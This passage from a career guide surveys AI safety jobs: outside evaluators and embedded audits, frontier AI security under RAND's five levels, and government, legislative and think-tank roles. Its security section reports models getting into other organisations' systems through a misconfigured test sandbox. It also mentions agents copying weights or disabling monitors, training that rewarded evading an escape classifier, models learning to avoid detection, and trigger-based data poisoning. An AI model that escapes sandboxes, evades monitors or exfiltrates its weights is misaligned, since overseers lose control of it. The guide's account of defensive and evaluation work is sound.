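| Company teams | Usually the deepest, including unreleased models and the people who trained them | Low, since managers who want to release the model also employ the testers | The company |
| Government institutes | Public models, plus whatever companies agree to share | Separate from the companies, but subject to political priorities | Taxpayers |
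| Independent nonprofits | From public models only to nearly the access of an employee | Own methods and conclusions, but companies control access to private information | Mostly donors |
| Commercial contractors | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the client also buys or sells other services | The client |

Staff on company teams are best placed to get a problem fixed before release, but have less freedom to tell the public about it. Nonprofits have different funding arrangements. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can hire without charging the companies. Contractors may work for governments too. In 2025, Scale AI's *Scale Selected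 as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced an agreement to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute.

### Embedded evaluators and outside audits

An outsider who tests a finished model can't see how the developer trained it. METR warned in its GPT-5.6 Sol summary that it might worry more if later models seemed to behave better, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Checking for that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

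In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and office space, and could see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The job involves more investigation than the GPT-5.6 Sol test did. METR proposes to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour when something goes wrong, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

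OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of what was promised. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to some staff. None of them will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

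So far these arrangements account for few jobs, and some last only weeks. They could grow, since six people can't read everything a large AI company produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that a team of this size would spend most of its time just keeping up (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The companies have also discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Nonprofits would then need a separate team for each company.

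Illinois should provide steadier demand. Its new law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and checks whether the company complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. Much of this will resemble ordinary compliance auditing, so lawyers and professional auditors may be as useful as people who can design a benchmark. Few companies are large enough to need an audit, which limits the number of jobs.

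CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813, which covers how outside organisations can assess compliance with state law. A registry may make auditing a more recognised profession, but it doesn't give auditors any clients. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted that California's frontier AI law, unlike Illinois's, doesn't require an independent audit.

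### Judging companies they depend on

Critics object that evaluators depend on the companies they judge. The company decides whom to invite and what to show them, and it may not invite back an evaluator who causes too much trouble. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary. METR understood that the team would only check for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

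The companies' recent conduct gives the objection more weight. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. OpenAI also fired three employees that month for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC, *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

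Evaluators' financial ties to AI developers are a separate problem. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

The best reply is that some evaluators do publish criticism. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic later gave METR more access. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Newer evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, still needs Anthropic's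 approval to publish.

Evaluators can also test public models without asking the developers. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations, three of which had no company involvement. Those three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so all of METR's published evaluations of American models have relied on the developers' cooperation.

Audit laws could reduce that dependence. Illinois requires developers to give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. It also requires checks for conflicts of interest. But the developer still hires the auditor, who may want the contract again the next year.

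## Security work that protects frontier AI

Security staff at an AI company try to stop outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing or tampering with its models. Increasingly, they also have to stop the models from getting into systems they aren't authorized to use. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic describes the goal as preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models.

### What they protect, and from whom

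A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains that a thief who had them could avoid the expense of training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words). In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky says the thief could also retrain the model, undoing whatever the developer had done to make it safe.

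Companies also want to protect their training methods, which are harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an employee can reveal a method in a brief conversation, and a visitor can read one off a screen. Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, so that each person knows only the part they need. Protecting methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work.

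The systems that run AI agents need protection from both outsiders and the agents themselves. An outsider who manipulates an agent could use whatever access the agent has. An agent might also cause harm on its own, for example by copying its weights elsewhere or disabling the software that monitors it.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others, such as a military takeover of the building, are more than a company's security team could handle alone.

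### RAND's five security levels and the jobs behind them

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorted attackers into five grades by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each. Every level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The last column of this table is an inference from those measures, because RAND doesn't list jobs.

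| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Jobs it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular updates, access logs | General security engineers |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, outside reviews, responders always available | Security engineers, incident responders, penetration testers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly limited access to weights, monitoring for unusual activity, an insider-threat programme | Detection engineers, insider-risk investigators |
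| SL4 | Leading state-backed hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, searches for unknown flaws | Hardware and data-centre security engineers, vulnerability researchers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, mathematically verified hardware, protection for key staff | Researchers on new defences, hardware verification specialists |

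**Security engineers** build the systems that control access. At SL3, they would replace direct access to the weights with a software interface that lets researchers run experiments but makes copying difficult. They would also try to reduce the number of people with access. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could never be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

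**Detection and response** staff look for signs of a break-in. They set up decoy systems and investigate unusual activity, such as an employee's account opening files it has never used before. The employee may have changed projects, or someone may have stolen the password. Somebody qualified has to be available at all hours, so these jobs often involve being on call.

**Insider-risk** staff deal with employees who might steal information or be bribed or blackmailed. RAND's second level doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*, Anthropic announced measures against insider risk in 2025, including clearance levels, role-based permissions and incentives for reporting risks. This work could suit a former investigator or counter-intelligence officer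 who doesn't program.

**Hardware and data-centre security** engineers make model weights physically difficult to steal. One measure RAND discusses limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. If the weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets out at most one megabyte a second, copying them would take about 11.6 days, which gives the detection team time to notice. At a tenth of that speed, it would take almost four months. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate users, but others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

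**Researchers who develop new defences** are needed most at SL5, the top security level, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Researchers have since begun turning SL5 into requirements for data centres, in a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

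Companies may also have basic security work left to do. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops, which would not meet RAND's SL2.

### How it differs from ordinary security

Much of the work would be familiar to anyone who has protected a bank or a cloud provider. RAND expects most security experts to recognise most of the attacks on its list, and SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of standard good practice.

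Unlike most businesses, frontier AI companies have to plan for a foreign intelligence agency that makes them a top priority. The weights are also hard to protect because the company needs them running all the time to answer customers, so it can't just keep them in offline storage. Some attacks are specific to AI. In distillation, an attacker trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, copying some of its abilities without touching the weights. An attacker might also poison the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a particular trigger. RAND's experts agreed that they were very uncertain how feasible the AI-specific attacks on its list were.

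The biggest change in security work is that the intruder may be the company's own model. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. The models didn't need to break out of the contractor's test environment, because it had internet access by mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment for defence, when it needed several layers.

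Many of the changes Anthropic then asked outside testers to make are ordinary network security, such as blocking internet access by default, keeping access keys outside the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent works) and checking the configuration before every test. Less familiar changes include asking the model to try to escape before the test starts, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers were also asked to check that the task is possible, because agents often look for another way when they can't complete a task. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet rather than claim that it has no access, since the claim may be wrong.

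Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. When the company added a similar classifier to training, it had to change the design to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier. A conventional security engineer who didn't know how training works would probably not anticipate that problem.

### How much demand there is

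*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses AI safety and security vacancies that 80,000 Hours advertised between March 2023 and March 2026. 80,000 Hours tagged 314 (48.7%) of the 645 vacancies at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as needing information security skills. Software engineering came next at 39.2%, followed by research at 37.1%, and a vacancy could have several tags.

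The figure of one half covers only company jobs listed on the 80,000 Hours job board, not all jobs at AI companies. The board leaves out the companies' ordinary product jobs, so security was bound to make up a large share. The data may also count some jobs twice and omit those that companies filled without advertising. Zurek gives one figure for all three years, so readers can't tell from it whether demand grew. Still, security was the most common skill among the company jobs 80,000 Hours thought worth listing. It wasn't among the most common at nonprofits or public institutions, so someone who doesn't want to work for an AI company will have fewer options.

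Anthropic's reassignment of its own staff is another sign of demand. In August 2026 the company disclosed that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort had begun in early April, well before the July disclosures. Some researchers moved too, and product teams paused most new features. The work included reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and blocking outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

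The company did something similar later in the year. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the model's weights better. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

Delaying products to improve security shows that Anthropic needs the work done. But it used existing employees both times, as AI companies do for other implementation jobs, so these moves are weaker evidence of how many outsiders it will hire.

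### Could AI do this work instead?

The main doubt about a security career is that AI may soon find and fix flaws better than people can. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, the team behind the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the previous year. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says this is typical of what AI is finding across the industry.

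AI is already changing junior security jobs. In SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026), Cisco engineer Omar Santos says AI agents are now generally effective at sorting alerts and checking them against known threats. This work used to be the core of an entry-level analyst's job, but analysts now spend more of their time supervising agents. When Cisco asked security leaders for up to three investment priorities, 36% chose AI-powered defence and 25% chose people.

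The usual reply is that AI also creates more to defend against. Attackers can use the same models, and a company that runs thousands of agents has more activity to monitor. Anthropic said it began its April effort because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Finding flaws is also only part of the work, since somebody has to decide which ones matter and check that the fixes don't break anything.

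Figures from the AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group founded by Cisco, offer some support for both views. Demand for cybersecurity workers in the G7 countries rose 9.5% in the six months to March 2026, compared with the same period a year earlier. It rose 65% for roles with senior titles, but only 5.9% for junior ones.

These figures can't settle the question. They end just before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they don't include employers' reactions to models as good as Mythos at finding flaws. They also cover all cybersecurity, of which frontier AI is a tiny part. Consortium members such as Cisco and Microsoft sell security and AI products, so they benefit from reporting that employers need both.

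RAND's list of attacks gives a better idea of which jobs will last. Twelve of the 38 attacks involve physical access or human weaknesses such as bribery, and RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. Even if a model found every bug in the code, the company would still be exposed to a disgruntled employee. A company worried about its own models also has good reason not to rely on them alone for security. Jobs that consist mainly of searching code or sorting alerts look much less likely to last.

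### Who can move into it

80,000 Hours argues that security professionals can learn what they need about AI much faster than AI specialists can learn security. Its reasons are that the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and can be self-taught or picked up at work, while learning to think like an attacker takes long practice. The reasons are plausible, but 80,000 Hours gives no data on how long either group takes.

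RAND's higher levels support the claim. From SL3 upwards, the security team needs direct experience of attackers such as state-backed hackers, which nobody can get from a course. The job advertisements in Zurek's analysis fit the claim too. At AI companies, only 52 of the 314 security vacancies (17%) also had a research tag, compared with 32 of 45 (71%) at universities. The tags cover only the most important skills for each job, but they suggest that the claim applies much better to defending a company than to inventing new defences. It is probably weakest in AI control, where researchers try to build safeguards that work even if the model is trying to get round them. They have to understand both how systems fail and how models behave.

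AI companies' own engineers can also be useful sooner than the claim might suggest. Most of the Anthropic teams that moved to the hardening effort met their targets within a few months. But a security team set the direction, so this doesn't show that the engineers could have planned the defences themselves.

An experienced security professional should start applying now and learn about AI along the way. 80,000 Hours says shortages are worst in infrastructure security, hardware and verification (checking what others are building and running), and among people who know both security and machine learning well. It helps to be able to work in the United States or Britain and to get a security clearance. The main drawback is that small AI safety organisations may have nobody who can review a security specialist's work, and some of that work may never get used.

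A software or machine-learning engineer has the best chance of moving into security through work where knowledge of AI matters most, such as building sandboxes and monitoring agents. Someone already at an AI company could ask to join a security project and learn from experienced colleagues.

Beginners have the hardest time. 80,000 Hours advises them to specialise quickly in one narrow area, such as a single technique in AI control, or to join a fellowship or a strong academic group. Karnofsky notes that security is a mature field, so people can learn it elsewhere and then apply it to AI. That is still good advice, but many people used to start by sorting alerts, and AI agents are changing those jobs fastest. A beginner would do better to look for a first job building systems or investigating real incidents, even if it has nothing to do with AI.

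## Civil service, national security and legislative jobs

An AI company can decide how well to protect its own models, but only a government can require its competitors to meet the same standard. Civil servants and legislative staff draft these rules and check whether companies follow them. They also buy AI systems, test models, brief ministers and negotiate with other countries.

### How a government job shapes policy

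Officials often settle most of a rule's details before a politician announces it. In October 2026 Scott Kupor, who runs the US government's personnel agency, suggested that independent auditors could report on AI companies' security to the companies' boards. Officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Somebody in an agency would have to turn that idea into a draft, deciding which companies it covers, what the auditors can see and what happens to a company that refuses. Government lawyers would check that the agency has the power to do it. The person in charge then usually chooses from a few options in a short briefing paper, so whoever writes it has a good deal of influence.

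Governments can also shape policy through what they buy. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, though the National Security Agency was reportedly using one of its models. Procurement officers and lawyers negotiate these contracts, and technical staff can tell them whether a limit on use would work in practice.

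Diplomats negotiate international agreements on AI. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on AI risks. Officials usually negotiate most of the text of such a declaration before ministers arrive, and they need specialists who know which commitments their own government could keep.

### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main US body for testing AI models. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in most official communications, according to Mondaq's *The White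 House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. Job seekers may therefore need to search federal vacancies for both the old and new terms.

CAISI's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, which uses the older name, describes a role that combines evaluation with intelligence analysis. The person hired tests American and foreign models, tracks how fast AI is progressing, and works with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also build software for the tests and explain the findings to other parts of government.

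CAISI's rules for applicants differ a lot from a company's. Staff read only the first two pages of a résumé. Applicants must qualify through experience, paid or unpaid, so a doctorate doesn't help by itself. The lower of the two grades on offer requires a year of specialised experience equivalent to GS-12, a fairly senior professional grade on the main federal pay scale. The higher grade requires a year at the equivalent of GS-14, including experience leading technical teams.

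CAISI is filling this job through direct-hire authority, a faster procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Under this authority, the agency doesn't have to score and rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. The appointment can last up to four years, and the first year may be a trial. The employee loses the job at the end of a trial year unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest.

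Other routes target younger people. Tech Force places technologists in federal agencies for two years. The Pentagon's "War Force" also recruits young people for two years and promises them access to policymaking (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). Most of these recruits will help agencies use AI, so anyone interested in safety may want to ask which team they would join. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which Kupor runs, set a goal that at least 33% of external hires across government should be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

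US federal agencies can hire noncitizens only in narrow circumstances, and normally only citizens can access classified information. Noncitizens will usually have more options at think tanks. An agency or contractor has to sponsor a security clearance, usually after making a job offer. Investigators look at foreign contacts, debts, drug use, criminal records and whether the applicant told the truth on the form. The process can take from a few months to more than a year.

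### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, mainly does technical work, while other officials in the department advise ministers on legislation. When ministers want a bill, policy officials and departmental lawyers write instructions for the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, whose lawyers draft the text. Specialists in hacking may prefer the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

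The Institute advertises directly for engineers and researchers, often on fixed-term contracts. Generalists can apply for individual policy jobs or the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate programme. Civil service recruitment must be open and based on merit, so applicants typically have to give written examples of how they meet each published criterion. People from technology companies often underestimate this requirement and send an ordinary CV.

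Britain's nationality rules for civil servants are looser than those in the United States. Most civil service jobs are open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and many Europeans with settled status. Jobs at GCHQ and some sensitive civil service posts are reserved for British citizens.

All recruits go through a baseline check of identity, employment history, right to work and criminal record. More sensitive jobs require one of three main levels of national security vetting: a Counter-Terrorist Check, a Security Check or, for frequent access to top-secret material, Developed Vetting. Departments typically expect applicants to have lived in Britain for about three years for the first, five for the second and ten for the third. A recent immigrant may therefore be eligible for a job but unable to get the clearance for it.

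### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Its staff can request documents, evaluate models and investigate possible breaches. The Commission can then fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI has no comparable power to penalise companies, so the AI Office is a better choice for someone who wants to enforce rules.

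The EU hires permanent officials through competitions that can take a year or more. The AI Office has also recruited technology specialists and lawyers as contract agents, who work for a fixed term and go through a shorter selection process. National governments can lend the Commission their own civil servants as seconded national experts. Recent graduates can apply for the Blue Book traineeship, a paid five-month placement.

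Staff normally need EU citizenship and a good command of two EU languages. The citizenship rule bars British and American applicants from most of these jobs unless they are also EU citizens. Anyone who handles information classified as EU Confidential or above also needs a security clearance, and their own country does the vetting.

### Working for a legislator

In the US Congress, a staffer works in a member's personal office or for a committee. A member of the House of Representatives can employ up to 18 permanent staff, some of whom deal only with constituents. A legislative assistant may cover AI alongside health, transport and several other subjects. The assistant recommends how the member should vote, meets lobbyists, drafts questions for hearings and looks for other members to support a bill. Assistants have a lot of access to the member they work for but little time to study the subjects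 they cover.

Committee staff specialise more. They plan hearings, choose witnesses and negotiate the text that members will vote on. The chair and the senior member of the other party each have their own staff. They work on bills such as Representative Jay Obernolte's, which would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million when the House science committee considered the bill, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. The committee approved the bill unanimously. Staff would have to estimate CAISI's needs and work out what both parties could accept.

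Staff in legislators' personal offices and on committees have no vote. Their influence depends on the legislator's trust and on being the person who has read the bill. Junior staff in personal offices often stay in a post for only a year or two because the hours are long and the pay is modest. Committee staff tend to stay longer, though many lose their jobs when control of the chamber changes. Most people start as interns or junior assistants, but some experienced specialists go directly to a committee.

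The European Parliament has a similar division between members' assistants and advisers to the political groups. Assistants can become important negotiators. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German member Axel Voss, took part in the technical negotiations on the AI Act.

### From bill to law: New York's RAISE Act

Several kinds of staff worked on the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025. Its sponsors were Assembly member Alex Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at the software company Palantir, and Senator Andrew Gounardes.

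| Stage | What happened | Staff involved |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, early 2025 | Bores and Gounardes introduced matching bills | The sponsors' policy staff and the legislature's bill drafters |
| Amendment, spring 2025 | The sponsors revised the text before the vote | Sponsors' staff and lawyers for committees and party leaders |
| Passage, June 2025 | Both chambers passed the bill | Staff who brief members and schedule votes |
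| Negotiation, late 2025 | The governor's office sought major changes | The governor's lawyers and policy advisers, and the sponsors' offices |
| Signature, December 2025 | The governor signed, with agreed amendments to follow in 2026 | The same lawyers, then the bill drafters again |
| Enforcement, from January 2027 | A new office supervises companies | Regulators, technical specialists and the attorney general's lawyers |

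The version the legislature passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

The governor's office wanted a law much closer to California's frontier AI law, which focuses on transparency. The final agreement dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. But companies still have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The agreement also added an office within New York's Department of Financial Services.

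Some of the biggest changes came after the vote. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year, so a few lawyers can renegotiate a law that both chambers have already approved. A sponsor's staffer has to know the text well enough to say, sometimes within days, which concessions would make the law useless. The new office also offers jobs for people who would rather supervise companies than negotiate legislation.

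### Placement fellowships

Some nonprofits pay for specialists to work in government temporarily. TechCongress places technologists in Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

Both programmes choose fellows through written applications and interviews, then help them find a host. Applicants don't need much policy experience, but they must show they can explain a technical subject to non-specialists. Fellows interview with potential hosts, and either side can decline. TechCongress placements usually last under a year, while Horizon's can last up to two years. The nonprofit normally pays the fellow, so the host gets an extra staff member for free.

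Alumni have gone on to permanent jobs in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. As with MATS, it's hard to know how much the fellowships helped, because they select capable people who already want to do this work.

The main criticism is that private donors are buying influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that fellows from Horizon, whose main funder was Coefficient Giving, were working on AI policy in Senate offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this network was steering Washington's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms. They also worried that licensing rules could protect leading AI companies from competition. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic.

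Horizon replied that its funders don't choose or direct fellows, and that host offices decide whom to take and what work to give them. Private organizations have also long funded congressional staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, has run a fellowship for scientists since 1973. House ethics rules bar fellows from doing work that benefits their sponsor.

Horizon's reply addresses the claim that donors give fellows orders. But a donor can also gain influence by paying for more people who care about one subject. An office that would not have spent its own money on an AI specialist may accept a free one, and that person's priorities will probably affect the advice it gets. But the office can ignore the advice, and without fellows it might depend more on company lobbyists. Fellows can reduce the problem by telling their hosts who pays them.

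### Cuts, turnover and slow hiring

The risks of government jobs have recently been clearest in the United States. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, expected the federal workforce to shrink by about 300,000 people during 2025. Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme in February that year, which had long been a standard way for people with graduate degrees to enter federal service.

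The government later began recruiting again. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Official Teams Up With Right-Wing Influencers* describes a recruiting tour of university campuses and right-wing media that Kupor started in September 2026. Benny Johnson, an influencer who hosted him, urged people who want a very small federal government to apply. Traci DiMartini, a former head of personnel at the US tax agency, accused Kupor of using coded language to attract white Christian nationalists. OPM didn't respond to the outlet's questions. The tour may discourage people who disagree with the administration from applying, but it doesn't show that agencies select junior staff by their politics.

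Tech Force has hired more slowly than planned. It set out to recruit about 1,000 people and had about 500 by 18 November 2026, almost a year after its launch, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the programme was going really well. Applicants are safer keeping their current job and applying elsewhere until they have a written start date.

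CAISI had three leaders in four months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but replaced him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, then became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports an official's reply that Fall's appointment had been understood as interim from the start. But in April a department spokesman had announced Fall as "the next Director".

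Accounts of Burns's departure also differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. Mitchell's sources told her that Burns was still being brought on board when the department selected Fall. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

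Burns's case, often the first raised when people ask whether public statements can keep someone from being hired, concerned his employer rather than anything he had said. It also involved a director, whose appointment gets far more political attention than an engineer's. Statements can still matter after someone is hired. FedScoop reports that one official ended up on leave after a LinkedIn post about Tech Force. People who hope to work for governments of either party would be wise to criticise policies rather than politicians. But staying silent for years has a drawback too, because published analysis is one of the best ways to show an employer what they know.

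The work can also change. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. ABC News later confirmed that publication had stopped, and two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear politicians will suppress inconvenient findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The immediate problem for staff is that they may have nothing public to show for several years of work.

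CAISI also has little money. Its budget has been $10 million a year for three years, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee cost $250,000 including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needs more resources because the experts it wants can easily earn more in private companies. He hopes to recruit them for "tours of duty". It is sensible for applicants to see these jobs the same way, as a few years of useful work, and to have savings and a plan in case the job ends early.

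### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Trump had earlier said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the US military, but the announcement describes a group that coordinates the government's work on AI (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Its leaders are officials who already have other jobs, and the announcement doesn't mention recruitment or a budget.

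The Force has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites press reports that its charter also raises the possibility of requiring AI companies to notify the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. If Congress or an agency adopted that idea, someone would have to receive and investigate the reports. Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, could help agencies find those people, but his interview about the Force's work covered overseeing companies, not hiring.

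Democrats in Congress doubt that the Force will lead to enforceable rules. Any new jobs would probably be in existing agencies such as CAISI, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Homeland Security, so applicants have little reason to wait for the Force itself to advertise jobs.

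## Think-tank research, technical governance and law

Officials and legislative staff rarely have time to do research, so many of their ideas come from outside government. Think tanks study policy problems and recommend responses. Specialists in technical AI governance find out whether anyone could enforce a rule in practice. Lawyers work out what a rule means for the people who have to follow it, and sometimes help write it.

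### How one paper reached Congress

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the rules. Erich Grunewald, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

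In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared several ways for officials to check where a chip was after its sale. It recommended software that times how long a chip takes to answer a signal, and estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It advised chip companies to try the software first on the chips smugglers were most likely to target.

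Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export (ETO, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). That July the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill was not yet law, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

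IAPS (2025) claims in its annual review that the Chip Security Act incorporates its research and that the AI Action Plan reflects its recommendations. The review ends by asking for donations, so IAPS had a reason to present its influence favourably. Bill Foster, one of the Chip Security Act's sponsors, is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available, and independent experts agreed. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions another report, co-written by former Google head Eric Schmidt, that favours a similar approach.

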